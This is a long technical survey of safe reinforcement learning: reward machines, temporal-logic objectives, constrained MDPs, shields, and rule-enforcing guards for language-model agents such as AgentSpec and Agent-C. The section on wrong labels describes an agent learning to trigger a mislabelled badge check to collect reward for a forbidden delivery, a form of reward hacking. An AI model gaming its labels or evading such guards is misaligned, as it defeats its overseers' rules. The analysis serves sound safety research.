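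Other extensions remove the limit on counting. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack of symbols, of which the machine can use only the top one. In the paper's example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. The machine puts each outward move on the stack. At each step back, it removes the top symbol and compares it with the reverse of the agent's move. A finite-state machine cannot do this if routes can be arbitrarily long. Retracing a route can be useful for safety, since a rescue robot may need to leave a building by a route already found to be safe.

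However, the product process now includes everything that might be on the stack, which is about 1.4 million possible contents with four directions and up to ten moves. Machines with counters, an earlier extension, can express even more if they have at least two, and can grow just as fast. Varricchione and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the policy depend only on the top few symbols of the stack. In the maze, the top symbol is enough because it determines the next move home. They also give a test for whether a shortened view loses anything, but it involves first solving the full problem with a cap on the height of the stack.

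In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) object to the labelling function because someone has to write one for every environment, and it has to cover every task. They replace events with formulas about the environment's state. The courier's machine could enter "failed" whenever the robot's coordinates satisfy x > 6 and y < 2, without anyone defining an event called "server room". In their experiments, these machines performed as well as ordinary ones. A wrong boundary in a formula does the same harm as a wrong label, and because the formulas are numerical inequalities, they suit coordinates and speeds much better than camera images.

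An agent can also infer the machine from experience. In Krug and Neider's version, the agent starts with a one-state machine and compares the rewards it predicts with those the agent actually receives. When they differ, the agent stores the run as a counterexample, searches for a machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far, and starts learning its policy again. The inferred machine can be easier to understand than a neural network's memory. But someone must still specify the goal, because the environment must already give the right rewards. The agent also can't infer a prohibition from runs that never violate it. Until the courier enters the server room, its experience is equally consistent with a machine that has no rule against entering.

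### When the labels are wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the machine receives the right events. Suppose the camera that detects badge checks mistakes a visitor's badge for the courier's. The machine moves to "checked" and nothing moves it back, so this one wrong label corrupts every later reward that depends on the check, and the robot earns 19 points for a delivery that the office has forbidden. If the camera makes this mistake whenever the robot waits by the mailroom door, and waiting there loses fewer points than the detour to the reader, the best policy is to wait by the door, and the robot learns to trigger the label without a real badge check.

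Li and colleagues observed behaviour of this sort. They gave their agents the true rewards during training, so the errors affected only the agents' estimates of the machine's state. One agent had to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but couldn't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. The simplest method treated anything more than 50% likely as certain. An agent using it dug at a nearby square that it rated 60% likely to hold gold, found pyrite, and went straight to the depot. In a driving task, an agent using the same method reversed through an intersection, where it couldn't see the traffic light. Since the light was red less than half the time, the estimated machine state never recorded a violation.

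One possible remedy is to keep probabilities. This worked in the driving task, where the agent waited for green, but failed in the gold task. The method treated each dig as an independent chance of finding gold, so after k digs at a square with a 30% chance of gold, it put the probability of having found some at 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 51% after two digs. A square either holds gold or doesn't, so digging there twice is no better than digging once, but the agent kept digging in the same places.

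The clearest failure was in a cleaning task. Each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of needing no work, and the agent couldn't tell which ones needed work until it entered the kitchen. The same faulty arithmetic made an agent that wandered outside increasingly certain that all the chores were done, and it never went in.

The method that avoided these errors trained a network to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history. In every environment, the agent using it learned about as fast as an agent with perfect labels and reached about the same final performance. But the network must be trained on histories labelled with their true machine states, and Li and colleagues collected 2,000 runs for each of the three larger tasks. They warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn this way, which matters for safety rules because the rare transition is often the violation.

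Rare events are hard to detect reliably, even with a good sensor. Parac and colleagues give an example in which a sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the event has occurred, and the event occurs on 2 squares out of 108. When the sensor fires, the probability that the event has occurred is only 65%, because the other 106 squares produce many false alarms.

Their own method infers a reward machine from noisy labels and tracks the probability of being in each machine state. They tested it with detections that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, mostly with noise on one sensor. It solved the two simpler office tasks at every accuracy level. On the hardest, which required visiting four places in order, it succeeded at 100% and 90% but did worse at 80%. An earlier method that treated every label as correct did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with it, and it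 never converged on a good policy for the four-place task.

When detections were 80% accurate, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The drop at five is expected, because five independent labels that are each right with probability 0.8 are all right only about a third of the time.

This method will probably work less well outside the laboratory, for two reasons. It assumes the agent always knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, perhaps because a person is supervising. It also updates its probabilities as though errors at different steps were independent, the same assumption that kept the cleaning agent out of the kitchen. When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, which may repeat the same mistake at the same spot, even a hand-written machine led to mediocre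 policies.

### How the machine grows with the rules

Even with perfect labels, the machine can become large. The cleaning task has three chores that an agent can finish in any order, so the machine needs a state for each of the eight combinations of finished chores, plus one for leaving the house. Ten such chores would need more than a thousand states, and CRM would make more than a thousand updates on every move.

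Plain prohibitions add much less to the machine. The courier's machine already has a "failed" state, so each additional banned room needs only another transition into it. Rules add more when they require the machine to track separate facts about the past, such as "get a signature before leaving the third floor", or when they let the run continue after a violation and apply the penalty later.

A large machine is also hard for people to check. Li and colleagues left the diagram of their nine-state cleaning machine out of the paper because of its size. Designers can generate a machine from a logical formula instead of drawing it by hand. This gives them less to write and read, but it doesn't make the machine smaller.

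## Temporal logic specifications as objectives

The usual language for describing such tasks is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs. An LTL formula is a statement about a whole trajectory, even an endless one, and every trajectory either satisfies or violates it. When a formula serves as the objective, it replaces the return, and the best policy is the one most likely to produce a trajectory that satisfies it.

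### The courier's rules as formulas

Designers build formulas from basic statements, such as "the robot is in the server room", which the labelling function marks as true or false at each step. They combine these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with operators for time:

| Operator | Reading | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at the following step |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at that step or a later one |
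| G φ | always φ | φ is true at that step and every later one |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at that step or a later one, and φ is true at every step before then |

Three of the office's wishes translate like this:

- "Deliver the parcel at some point": F delivery
- "Never enter the server room": G ¬server
- "Don't deliver before the badge check": ¬delivery U check

Joining the three formulas with "and" specifies the courier's whole task. The last formula is a little stricter than the English. A courier that stays in the mailroom forever hasn't delivered anything too early, but it violates the formula because "until" requires the check to happen eventually. A variant called "weak until" drops that requirement.

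These formulas contain no numbers, so nobody has to decide how many points a delivery is worth compared with an entry into the server room. But they still involve trade-offs. If the only way to the desk carries a 1% risk of sliding into the server room, setting off satisfies the whole task 99% of the time and staying put never does, so setting off is better under this objective. Once the robot has entered the server room, the formula is false whatever happens next, so all later behaviour is equally good under the objective, including going in again.

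LTL also can't express modal objectives, such as that the courier should always be *able* to get back to the mailroom. If the courier never goes back, its trajectory looks the same whether the door behind it was open or locked. Expressing such objectives requires a different logic, with operators for what could happen next.

### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider distinguished safety properties of trajectories from liveness properties. If a trajectory violates a safety property, it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Never enter the server room" is a safety property, because a robot violates it as soon as it crosses the threshold. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite history. "Deliver the parcel at some point" is a liveness property, because a courier that hasn't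 delivered the parcel after a year could still deliver it the next day.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the badge rule, ¬delivery U check, combines "no delivery before a check" (safety) with "a check happens eventually" (liveness).

Prohibitions are usually safety properties, so a monitor can detect a violation and a shield can block the action that would make one unavoidable. Adding a deadline to a goal makes it a safety property too. For example, an agent told to "deliver within thirty steps" has clearly failed if it hasn't delivered by step thirty. Success is also clear by then, which matters a great deal for learning.

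### From a formula to a reward

Standard learning algorithms need rewards, so researchers usually translate the formula into one. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the typical procedure:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels and has some states marked as accepting. Software does this automatically.
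2. Run the automaton alongside the environment, which gives a product process like the one for reward machines.
3. Attach rewards to the product process so that a high return corresponds, at least roughly, to satisfying the formula.
4. Train the agent with a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

The courier's automaton has almost the same states as its reward machine: unchecked, checked, done and failed. But "done" doesn't end the run here, because "never" also covers the time after the delivery. If the robot enters the server room on its way back, the automaton moves from "done" to "failed" and stays there.

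"Done" is the accepting state. With a Büchi automaton, the most common type, a trajectory satisfies the formula if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. For the courier, this means reaching "done" and never leaving it. For a formula such as G F mailroom ("always, eventually, be in the mailroom"), it means returning to the mailroom forever.

A deterministic Büchi automaton can't recognise some properties, such as F G dock, "eventually stay in the charging dock for good". No finite history can show that the robot has arrived for the last time. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses an automaton that lets the agent guess when it has arrived for good. The agent guesses by taking an additional action, which moves the automaton into a part where leaving the dock counts as failure.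 A wrong guess makes that run fail, but the agent can guess differently in the next one.

Even a short formula can produce a large automaton. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' simulations, a robot on a small grid has to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger between visits, alert an adult if the baby wakes, and stay out of a danger zone. The formula fits on a few lines, but its automaton has 47 states and the product process has 940.

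### Why the obvious reward can favour the wrong policy

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) explains why the obvious reward for the third step, 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. The reward depends on how often the agent visits accepting states, but the formula only requires that the visits never stop. Suppose one policy is certain to reach an accepting state every ten steps, forever. Under another, there is a 50% chance that every step reaches one and a 50% chance that none does. The first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, yet their average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5.

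An earlier reward scheme, proposed in 2014 by Dorsa Sadigh and her colleagues, failed for another reason. It used Rabin automata, which list pairs of "good" events that must keep recurring and "bad" events that must eventually stop. Each pair had its own reward function, with a bonus for the good events and a penalty for the bad ones. Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample in which a robot moves among four cells arranged in a square. The robot starts in one corner, may settle in either neighbouring cell, and must never enter the opposite corner. Each move takes it to one of the two adjoining cells at random. It can satisfy the formula with certainty by moving once and then resting.

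But each of Sadigh's reward functions gives reward in only one of the two resting places. A robot that lands in the other one maximises that reward by moving on, although half of those moves end in the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, the robot ends up in the forbidden corner one time in three.

Hahn and colleagues' own method adds an exit to the product process. Each time the automaton accepts, the run moves to the exit with a small probability, 1 − ζ, and the agent's goal is to reach the exit. A policy that keeps accepting forever eventually gets there, however slowly, while one that accepts a few times and then stops probably won't. Bozkurt and colleagues get a similar effect with two discount factors. In accepting states, the agent earns a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In other states, it earns nothing, but the discount factor γ is much closer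 to 1, so waiting for the next accepting state reduces its return very little.

With the experimental values γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the slow but certain policy has a return of about 0.99 and the unreliable one has 0.5. Both returns are close to the policies' true probabilities of satisfying the formula.

The same settings also produced caution without anyone setting a penalty. In a grid where the robot slipped sideways 20% of the time, the shortest route to a safe resting place carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. The trained robot took another route that reached a safe place without that risk. Abel and colleagues got comparable caution from a per-step reward, but they had to work out the careful policies first.

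Both methods have a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. As Alur and colleagues note, in practice people choose a large default value and hope that it suffices. Hahn and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, in an environment with two chains of states. The first chain is full of accepting events but ends where there are none, while the second has none before its end, where they recur forever. With ζ near 0, Q-learning valued the two chains equally. Its estimate for the first chain fell to the correct value, zero, only at ζ = 0.9999.

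*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) removes the parameter by using the long-run average reward. Per-step rewards aren't enough for this. The paper's example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that goes once and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average as a car that never goes, because a single trip has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps. With a reward machine, however, the translation always works.

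The machine in this construction remembers the automaton's state and every transition seen so far. From these it identifies loops in which the agent could go on satisfying the formula forever, and it designates one action for each state in a loop. The agent earns 1 on every step in such a loop as long as it sticks to the designated actions, so a slow loop pays as well as a fast one. Here is how the rewards compare on the earlier example, if both policies use the designated actions:

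| | Slow but certain | Fast but unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the obvious reward | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of reaching the exit (Hahn and colleagues) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return with two discount factors (Bozkurt and colleagues) | about 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Average reward from the 2024 reward machine | 1 | 0.5 |

Recording every transition makes the machine exponentially large. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough.

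The paper also gives a learning method that solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. From some round onwards, all the resulting policies are optimal, but there is no bound on how long this takes. More recently, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) combined automata and average rewards with algorithms that never estimate the transition probabilities, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) studied how to guarantee optimality in the limit when the goal is to eventually reach a target state.

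An agent may not need to see the automaton. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), an agent without access to the automaton did better on LTL tasks than agents with access. It also learned the rule "some number of A's, then equally many B's", which takes more counting than any finite-state machine can do. But the optimality proofs for the older methods rely on the product with the automaton, so they don't necessarily cover such an agent.

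### A risk of one in 10,000

The difference between a discounted sum and a formula is easiest to see with a small, constant danger. Suppose a robot can drive in a slow gear, which is always safe, or a fast gear, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at each step. It earns 1 for every safe step and nothing after a disaster, and the discount factor is 0.99. The values of the two gears are

slow: 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

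fast: 0.9999 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9999) ≈ 99

The robot satisfies G ¬disaster with probability 1 in the slow gear and probability 0 in the fast gear. In the fast gear, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps and almost no chance of surviving 100,000. The discounted values differ by only 1% because most disasters would happen more than 1,000 steps from now, when a reward counts for less than a twenty-thousandth as much as a reward now.

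If the fast gear gives 2% more reward per safe step, its value rises to about 101 and the discounted agent chooses it. In general, for a small danger p per step, the agent prefers the risky option once its bonus exceeds about p / (1 − γ), which is 1% here. Raising γ to 0.9999 raises the break-even bonus to 100%. But the agent will then accept a danger of one in 100 million for a bonus of just over 0.01%, so no single discount factor makes it avoid danger in every case.

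Alur and colleagues prove that, if the transition probabilities are unknown, no discounted reward machine can guarantee that the optimal policy is the right one for "eventually reach" or "always avoid". Whatever rewards and discount factor a designer picks, some transition probabilities will make the wrong policy optimal. The proof covers any bounded reward, even one that depends on the entire history. Long-run average rewards, however, work for these two kinds of goal. In the example, the slow gear averages 1 and the fast gear averages 0, whatever the bonus.

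The formula no longer favors the slow gear if that gear carries even a one-in-a-billion risk per step, because the probability of staying safe forever is then 0 in both gears. The slow gear's discounted value, by contrast, stays close to 100. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if a policy that is optimal for a sufficiently accurate estimate of the environment is also nearly optimal in the real one. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, but "always avoid" is not. In their example, an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities leads to a policy that violates the rule with certainty, even though perfect compliance was possible.

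If a specification's "never, for all time" is taken literally, every policy may fail it equally, because few real machines have a risk of exactly zero.

### What finite experience can guarantee

The same sensitivity makes formulas hard to learn. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and after a number of samples calculable in advance, the algorithm's policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. This number may depend on the size of the environment but not on its unknown transition probabilities.

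*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows a guarantee of this kind with polynomially many samples if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies it. "Deliver within thirty steps" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver" and "never enter the server room" don't.

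Their argument uses two environments that look alike. In each, the agent waits in a starting state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p per try and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and most of the time nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess. To succeed with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

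N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For a 90% chance of success, that is about 16,000 samples if p is 1 in 10,000 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples is enough for every case. The result holds even if the agent can test any action in any state whenever it likes.

Yang et al. also ran existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., with different values of p. As p fell, the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply.

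Alur and colleagues independently proved that "always avoid" has no PAC algorithm. Their proof also relies on two nearly identical environments. The learner very probably sees the same data in both, but no policy does well in both. For example, a robot that tries the fast gear 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no accident, and its records then look the same as those of a perfectly safe gear. It would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing an accident.

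Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they set a weaker requirement. An agent that mistakes the fast gear for a safe one loses 1% of its value, which is within most tolerances. An algorithm can therefore keep its PAC guarantee even though the robot is certain to end in disaster.

### Deadlines, discounted logic and extra knowledge

No robot runs forever, so one reply is to give every rule a deadline. Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that a rule such as "Stay out of the server room for the next million steps" is learnable. Writing it directly in LTL would take a million terms, but researchers have designed more compact languages for such rules. The choice of deadline matters in the same way as the choice of discount factor. For example, the fast gear has a 99% chance of staying safe for 100 steps but a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000.

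Discounted versions of the logic instead weaken "always" and "eventually". In the version that Littman and others proposed in 2017, each operator expires at a random moment, so "always safe" becomes roughly "safe until a random deadline". With a 1% chance of expiry per step, the fast gear satisfies the rule with probability 0.99 and the slow gear with probability 1. The absolute prohibition is again reduced to a difference of 0.01 in probability, which a small advantage on another part of the task could outweigh. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, point out that discounted formulas mean something significantly different from the originals.

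*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves a more general result that explains why such changes help. An objective is PAC-learnable if, roughly, one can calculate how many steps determine the score to any desired precision. Discounted sums and rules with deadlines have this property. "Always avoid" lacks it, because a violation after a billion perfect steps still changes the result from true to false.

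Perez and colleagues keep the original logic and assume some knowledge of the environment instead. They define the ε-recurrence time, T, as the number of steps within which a run, with probability at least 1 − ε, settles into its permanent pattern and visits every state in it twice. For an environment with choices, T is the longest such time under any policy without memory. Given T, their algorithm has a PAC guarantee and needs a number of samples polynomial in T and the size of the environment.

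The algorithm treats any action the agent hasn't tried often enough as a sure success, so the agent tends to choose unfamiliar actions until it has good estimates of where they lead. In a test with 12 product states, 4 actions and T = 19, the algorithm took about 40 minutes and found an optimal policy in every run Perez and colleagues observed. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. By their formula, an action counts as familiar only after about 71 million tries in the same state, and even then the theorem guarantees only a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best possible, with 90% confidence. Perez and colleagues conclude that far fewer tries may be enough in practice.

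Someone still has to supply T. If T is unknown, a lower limit on the environment's transition probabilities gives an upper bound on it, but the bound can be enormous. With 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, it is about 22 billion steps. People know least about rare accidents, but setting such a limit for the two gears would require knowing beforehand that no accident is rarer than, say, one in 10,000.

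Prohibitions are also a problem during training, because an agent that treats every unfamiliar action as a success will try the forbidden ones many times. In a simulator this only takes computing time, but a robot trained in a real office would repeatedly enter the server room before it learned to stay out.

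## Enforcing a rule that must never be broken

The office can try four ways to keep the robot courier out of the server room. It can penalize the robot for each entry, limit the average number of entries per run, cap the number in every run, or install a shield, which blocks any action that would leave the robot without a guaranteed way to stay out.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the best policy is sure to satisfy | Entries during training |
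|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A number of points per entry | Nothing about entries | Yes |
| Limit on the average | A cost per entry and a limit | No more entries than the limit, on average | Yes |
| Budget for every run | A cost per entry and a budget | No run over budget, if going over costs infinitely many points | Yes |
| Shield | The rule and a model of what the environment could do | No entries, if the model and the labels are right | None, on the same condition |

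Suppose that a shortcut through the server room saves six moves, and therefore six points, on an ordinary delivery.

### Fines and limits on the average

A robot that is fined for breaking a rule will still break it whenever it expects to gain more than the fine takes away. With a fine of 10 points per entry, the shortcut leaves the robot 4 points worse off overall, but if building work makes the permitted route 25 moves longer than the shortcut, going in gains 15 points and becomes the best policy. A fine of 1,000 rules out deliberate entries on this floor, but the robot will still risk entering by accident. If a route past the open door saves four moves and carries a 0.3% risk of sliding in, the expected fine is only 3 points, so the robot takes that route.

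A constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, keeps the rule separate from the reward. The designer supplies a cost for each step and a limit d. The agent then looks for the highest expected return among policies whose expected total cost is at most d. If each entry costs 1 and d is 0.1, the best policy enters the server room in one run out of ten, because every entry saves six points and this rate exactly meets the limit. If the shortcut saves more on some days than on others, the best policy makes its permitted entries on the days when they save most.

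Algorithms usually find such a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. In the form given by *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over policies of [expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)]

For any fixed λ, the inner problem is an ordinary one with a fine of λ per entry. The algorithm raises the fine when the robot enters too often and lowers it when the robot is below the limit. For the courier, the fine settles at about 6 points, which cancels the gain from the shortcut. The limit therefore also works through a fine, but the algorithm sets the amount, which helps when circumstances change. If the shortcut later saves 25 moves, retraining raises the fine to about 25, and the robot still enters in at most one run in ten.

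The office could set the limit to zero, which permits no entries. But the expected number of entries can never be below zero, so the fine never comes down once it has risen. If even the most careful policy has a tiny chance of sliding in, no policy meets the limit, and the fine grows until deliveries hardly matter by comparison.

A limit on the average also doesn't control how the violations are distributed. An average of 0.1 could mean one entry in every tenth run or ten entries in one run out of a hundred. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that many algorithms for constrained problems limit only this average, which is a weaker requirement than safety at every step.

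In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) used two standard methods to train agents to keep their average safety cost within a limit, in a simulated double pendulum with no randomness in its motion. The resulting policies prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average cost was acceptable, but some individual runs were about as unsafe as those of an agent trained without a limit.

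### A budget for every run

Sootla and colleagues' own method adds the remaining budget, z, to the state. Leaving out discounting, the budget starts at z₀ = d and changes by

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − (safety cost of step t)

While the remaining budget z is at least zero, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, every step gives a reward of negative infinity. Any policy with a finite expected return must therefore stay within budget with probability 1. Since the state includes the remaining budget, the reward is again defined per step, and standard algorithms apply.

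The courier robot's budget is zero entries, so z only records whether it has ever gone in, as the "failed" state of its reward machine does. With a larger budget, the exact amount left matters, because a robot with one unit left should be more careful than one with five. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the double-pendulum agent, it became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did the task worse.

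Computers can't train agents with infinite penalties, so in practice the designer sets the penalty for exceeding the budget to a large number, n, which enough reward could outweigh. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows, but a larger n isn't always better in training. In the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually unsafe runs, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, apparently because of numerical errors.

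On a simpler pendulum task, three algorithms trained with the budget stayed within it in every test run, while methods that limit the average sometimes exceeded it. The tests covered 100 runs for each of five training attempts, and 500 runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. On a harder navigation task, a few runs did go over budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training. As with "always avoid", if every policy has some chance of failing, they all score equally badly under the objective.

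### How a shield is computed

A shield restricts what an agent can do, whereas fines, limits and budgets change what it tries to achieve. To compute a shield, the designer treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move.

Suppose the corridor to the server room has three squares, numbered 3, 2 and 1 by their distance from the open door. The floor slopes at square 1, so a robot there might slide through the door whatever it does. The computation goes like this:

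1. Start with every square except the server room itself.
2. Remove any square where each available action might lead to a square already excluded. Square 1 goes, because the robot might slide from it into the server room.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. Square 2 stays, because the robot can back up to square 3.

The remaining states form the winning region, where the robot can always avoid a violation, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in this region, so it blocks "forward" on square 2. Standing on square 1 breaks no rule, but from there the robot can't be sure of avoiding a violation. The shield ignores how likely the robot is to slide, so it blocks the move whether the chance is one in two or one in a million.

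If the rule depends on past events, the designer translates it into an automaton and runs the same computation on pairs of environment state and automaton state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this technique to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a controller for a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. After opening or closing the inlet valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds before changing it again. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, so opening it could add 6 litres before the controller can close it. The shield therefore stops the controller from opening the valve whenever the tank holds more than 93 litres. A desktop computer took less than a second to produce this shield from a game with 602 states.

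The water-tank agents learned an optimal policy with or without a shield, but they learned it much sooner with one. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and did not affect how well the agent learned. In a small grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties never earned as much reward as a shielded agent. All these shields used models that matched the simulators, so the results show what shielding can do when the designer knows the environment well.

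A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, because the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield must then stay on after training. Without it, the courier might walk into the server room.

### Why shields enforce only safety properties

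A shield blocks individual actions, so it can only prevent a violation that some particular action makes unavoidable. Any run that violates a safety property does so within finitely many steps, so it always contains such an action. A liveness property such as "eventually deliver the parcel" can be violated without one. A robot that waits one more step can still deliver the parcel later, so the shield never has grounds to block waiting, and the robot can break the rule by waiting forever.

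A deadline changes this. If the courier must deliver within thirty steps, the shield can block waiting once the robot has just enough steps left to deliver, provided nothing in the environment could delay it further. Without a deadline, the incentive to deliver has to come from the reward. A shield can even hinder the task, since staying in the mailroom forever obeys every prohibition. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one attempt to address this problem.

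### Wrong models and learned shields

No algorithm can learn "always avoid" from a number of samples fixed in advance. A shield avoids this limit because the designer specifies in a model which outcomes are possible. If the model leaves out the slope at square 1, the winning region includes that square and the robot may slide into the server room. If the model wrongly allows for a slide from anywhere on the floor, the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

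If the environment does something that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count it as a win for the agent, because the shield is guaranteed to work only where the model is correct. From then on, the shield allows every action and so offers no further protection, though an office could use such an event as an alarm and stop the robot.

Wrong labels can undermine a shield just as they can corrupt a reward machine. If the robot's map puts the server-room wall a metre from its true position, the robot can enter the room while the shield registers a permitted square.

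De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, tried to do without a model. The name comes from a device that limits what droids can do in *Star Wars*. Their bolt is separate from the agent and has its own sensors. It checks temporal formulas, gives the agent extra reward when they are satisfied, and sends the agent each formula's progress.

In one example, a robot waiter had to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot couldn't recognise guests or judge their ages, but the bolt could. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rules after about a minute.

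Since the bolt acts only through rewards, it can discourage the agent from breaking a rule but can't prevent it. De Giacomo and colleagues say they don't guarantee obedience during training or afterwards. Their proof that the agent can learn an optimal policy also has a gap, because it assumes that the agent's state and the progress of the formulas are enough to predict what the bolt's sensors will register next. In their version of the video game Breakout, the agent must clear columns of bricks from left to right, but only the bolt sees the bricks. Whether the next hit clears a column depends on which bricks are left, and the agent can't tell which those are.

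Other researchers keep the shield but learn its model from data. Simple estimates aren't safe enough, because a rare danger, such as the fast gear's, may not appear in the data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore learns a range of possible transition probabilities and builds a shield that is safe, with high confidence, during and after training. As the data accumulate, the range narrows and the shield allows more actions.

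Learned shields depend on different assumptions:

- *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the transition probabilities during training, but the designer must already know all the states and which transitions are possible.
- *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) handles continuous motion, but its guarantee requires smooth dynamics and a model that estimates its own errors correctly.
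- *ProSh* (2025) needs no explicit model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future risk, which may be poor early in training. Its theory mainly covers environments without randomness.

These methods guarantee only that the rule will hold with high probability. For many purposes this is an improvement, since classic shields are often too conservative to be useful. But the office must then decide how much risk to accept, a decision that a strict prohibition was supposed to make unnecessary.

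### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an order or pays a refund. Rules about these calls are often easier to enforce than the courier's. An agent can break the rule "identify the customer before opening an order" only by making a particular call. A guard can refuse that call, and doing nothing is safe, so the guard doesn't need to plan ahead against the environment. It can also determine from the finite record of earlier calls whether the next one is allowed. *VIGIL* (2026) does this with a single query to an automatic solver.

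*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. In tests with a simulated household robot, the agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. Hand-written rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

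Results for a code-writing agent were more mixed. The rules flagged 333 programs, and human reviewers judged 58 of them harmless. When the requests were for code with a side-channel vulnerability, which leaks secrets through clues such as timing, the rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs the agent tried to run.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a stricter guard, Agent-C. Its rules can refer to earlier calls and to the contents of a database, so it can check that the customer has identified themselves and that the order is theirs. When the model proposes a forbidden call, Agent-C makes it generate another. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges whether the agent is following a written policy. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on ordinary customer-service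 tasks for a shop (the times also include airline tasks):

| Guard | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed within the rules | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 26% | 333 seconds |
| DynaGuard | 23% | 10% | 494 seconds |
| AgentSpec | 16% | 37% | 409 seconds |
| Agent-C | 0% | 53% | 480 seconds |

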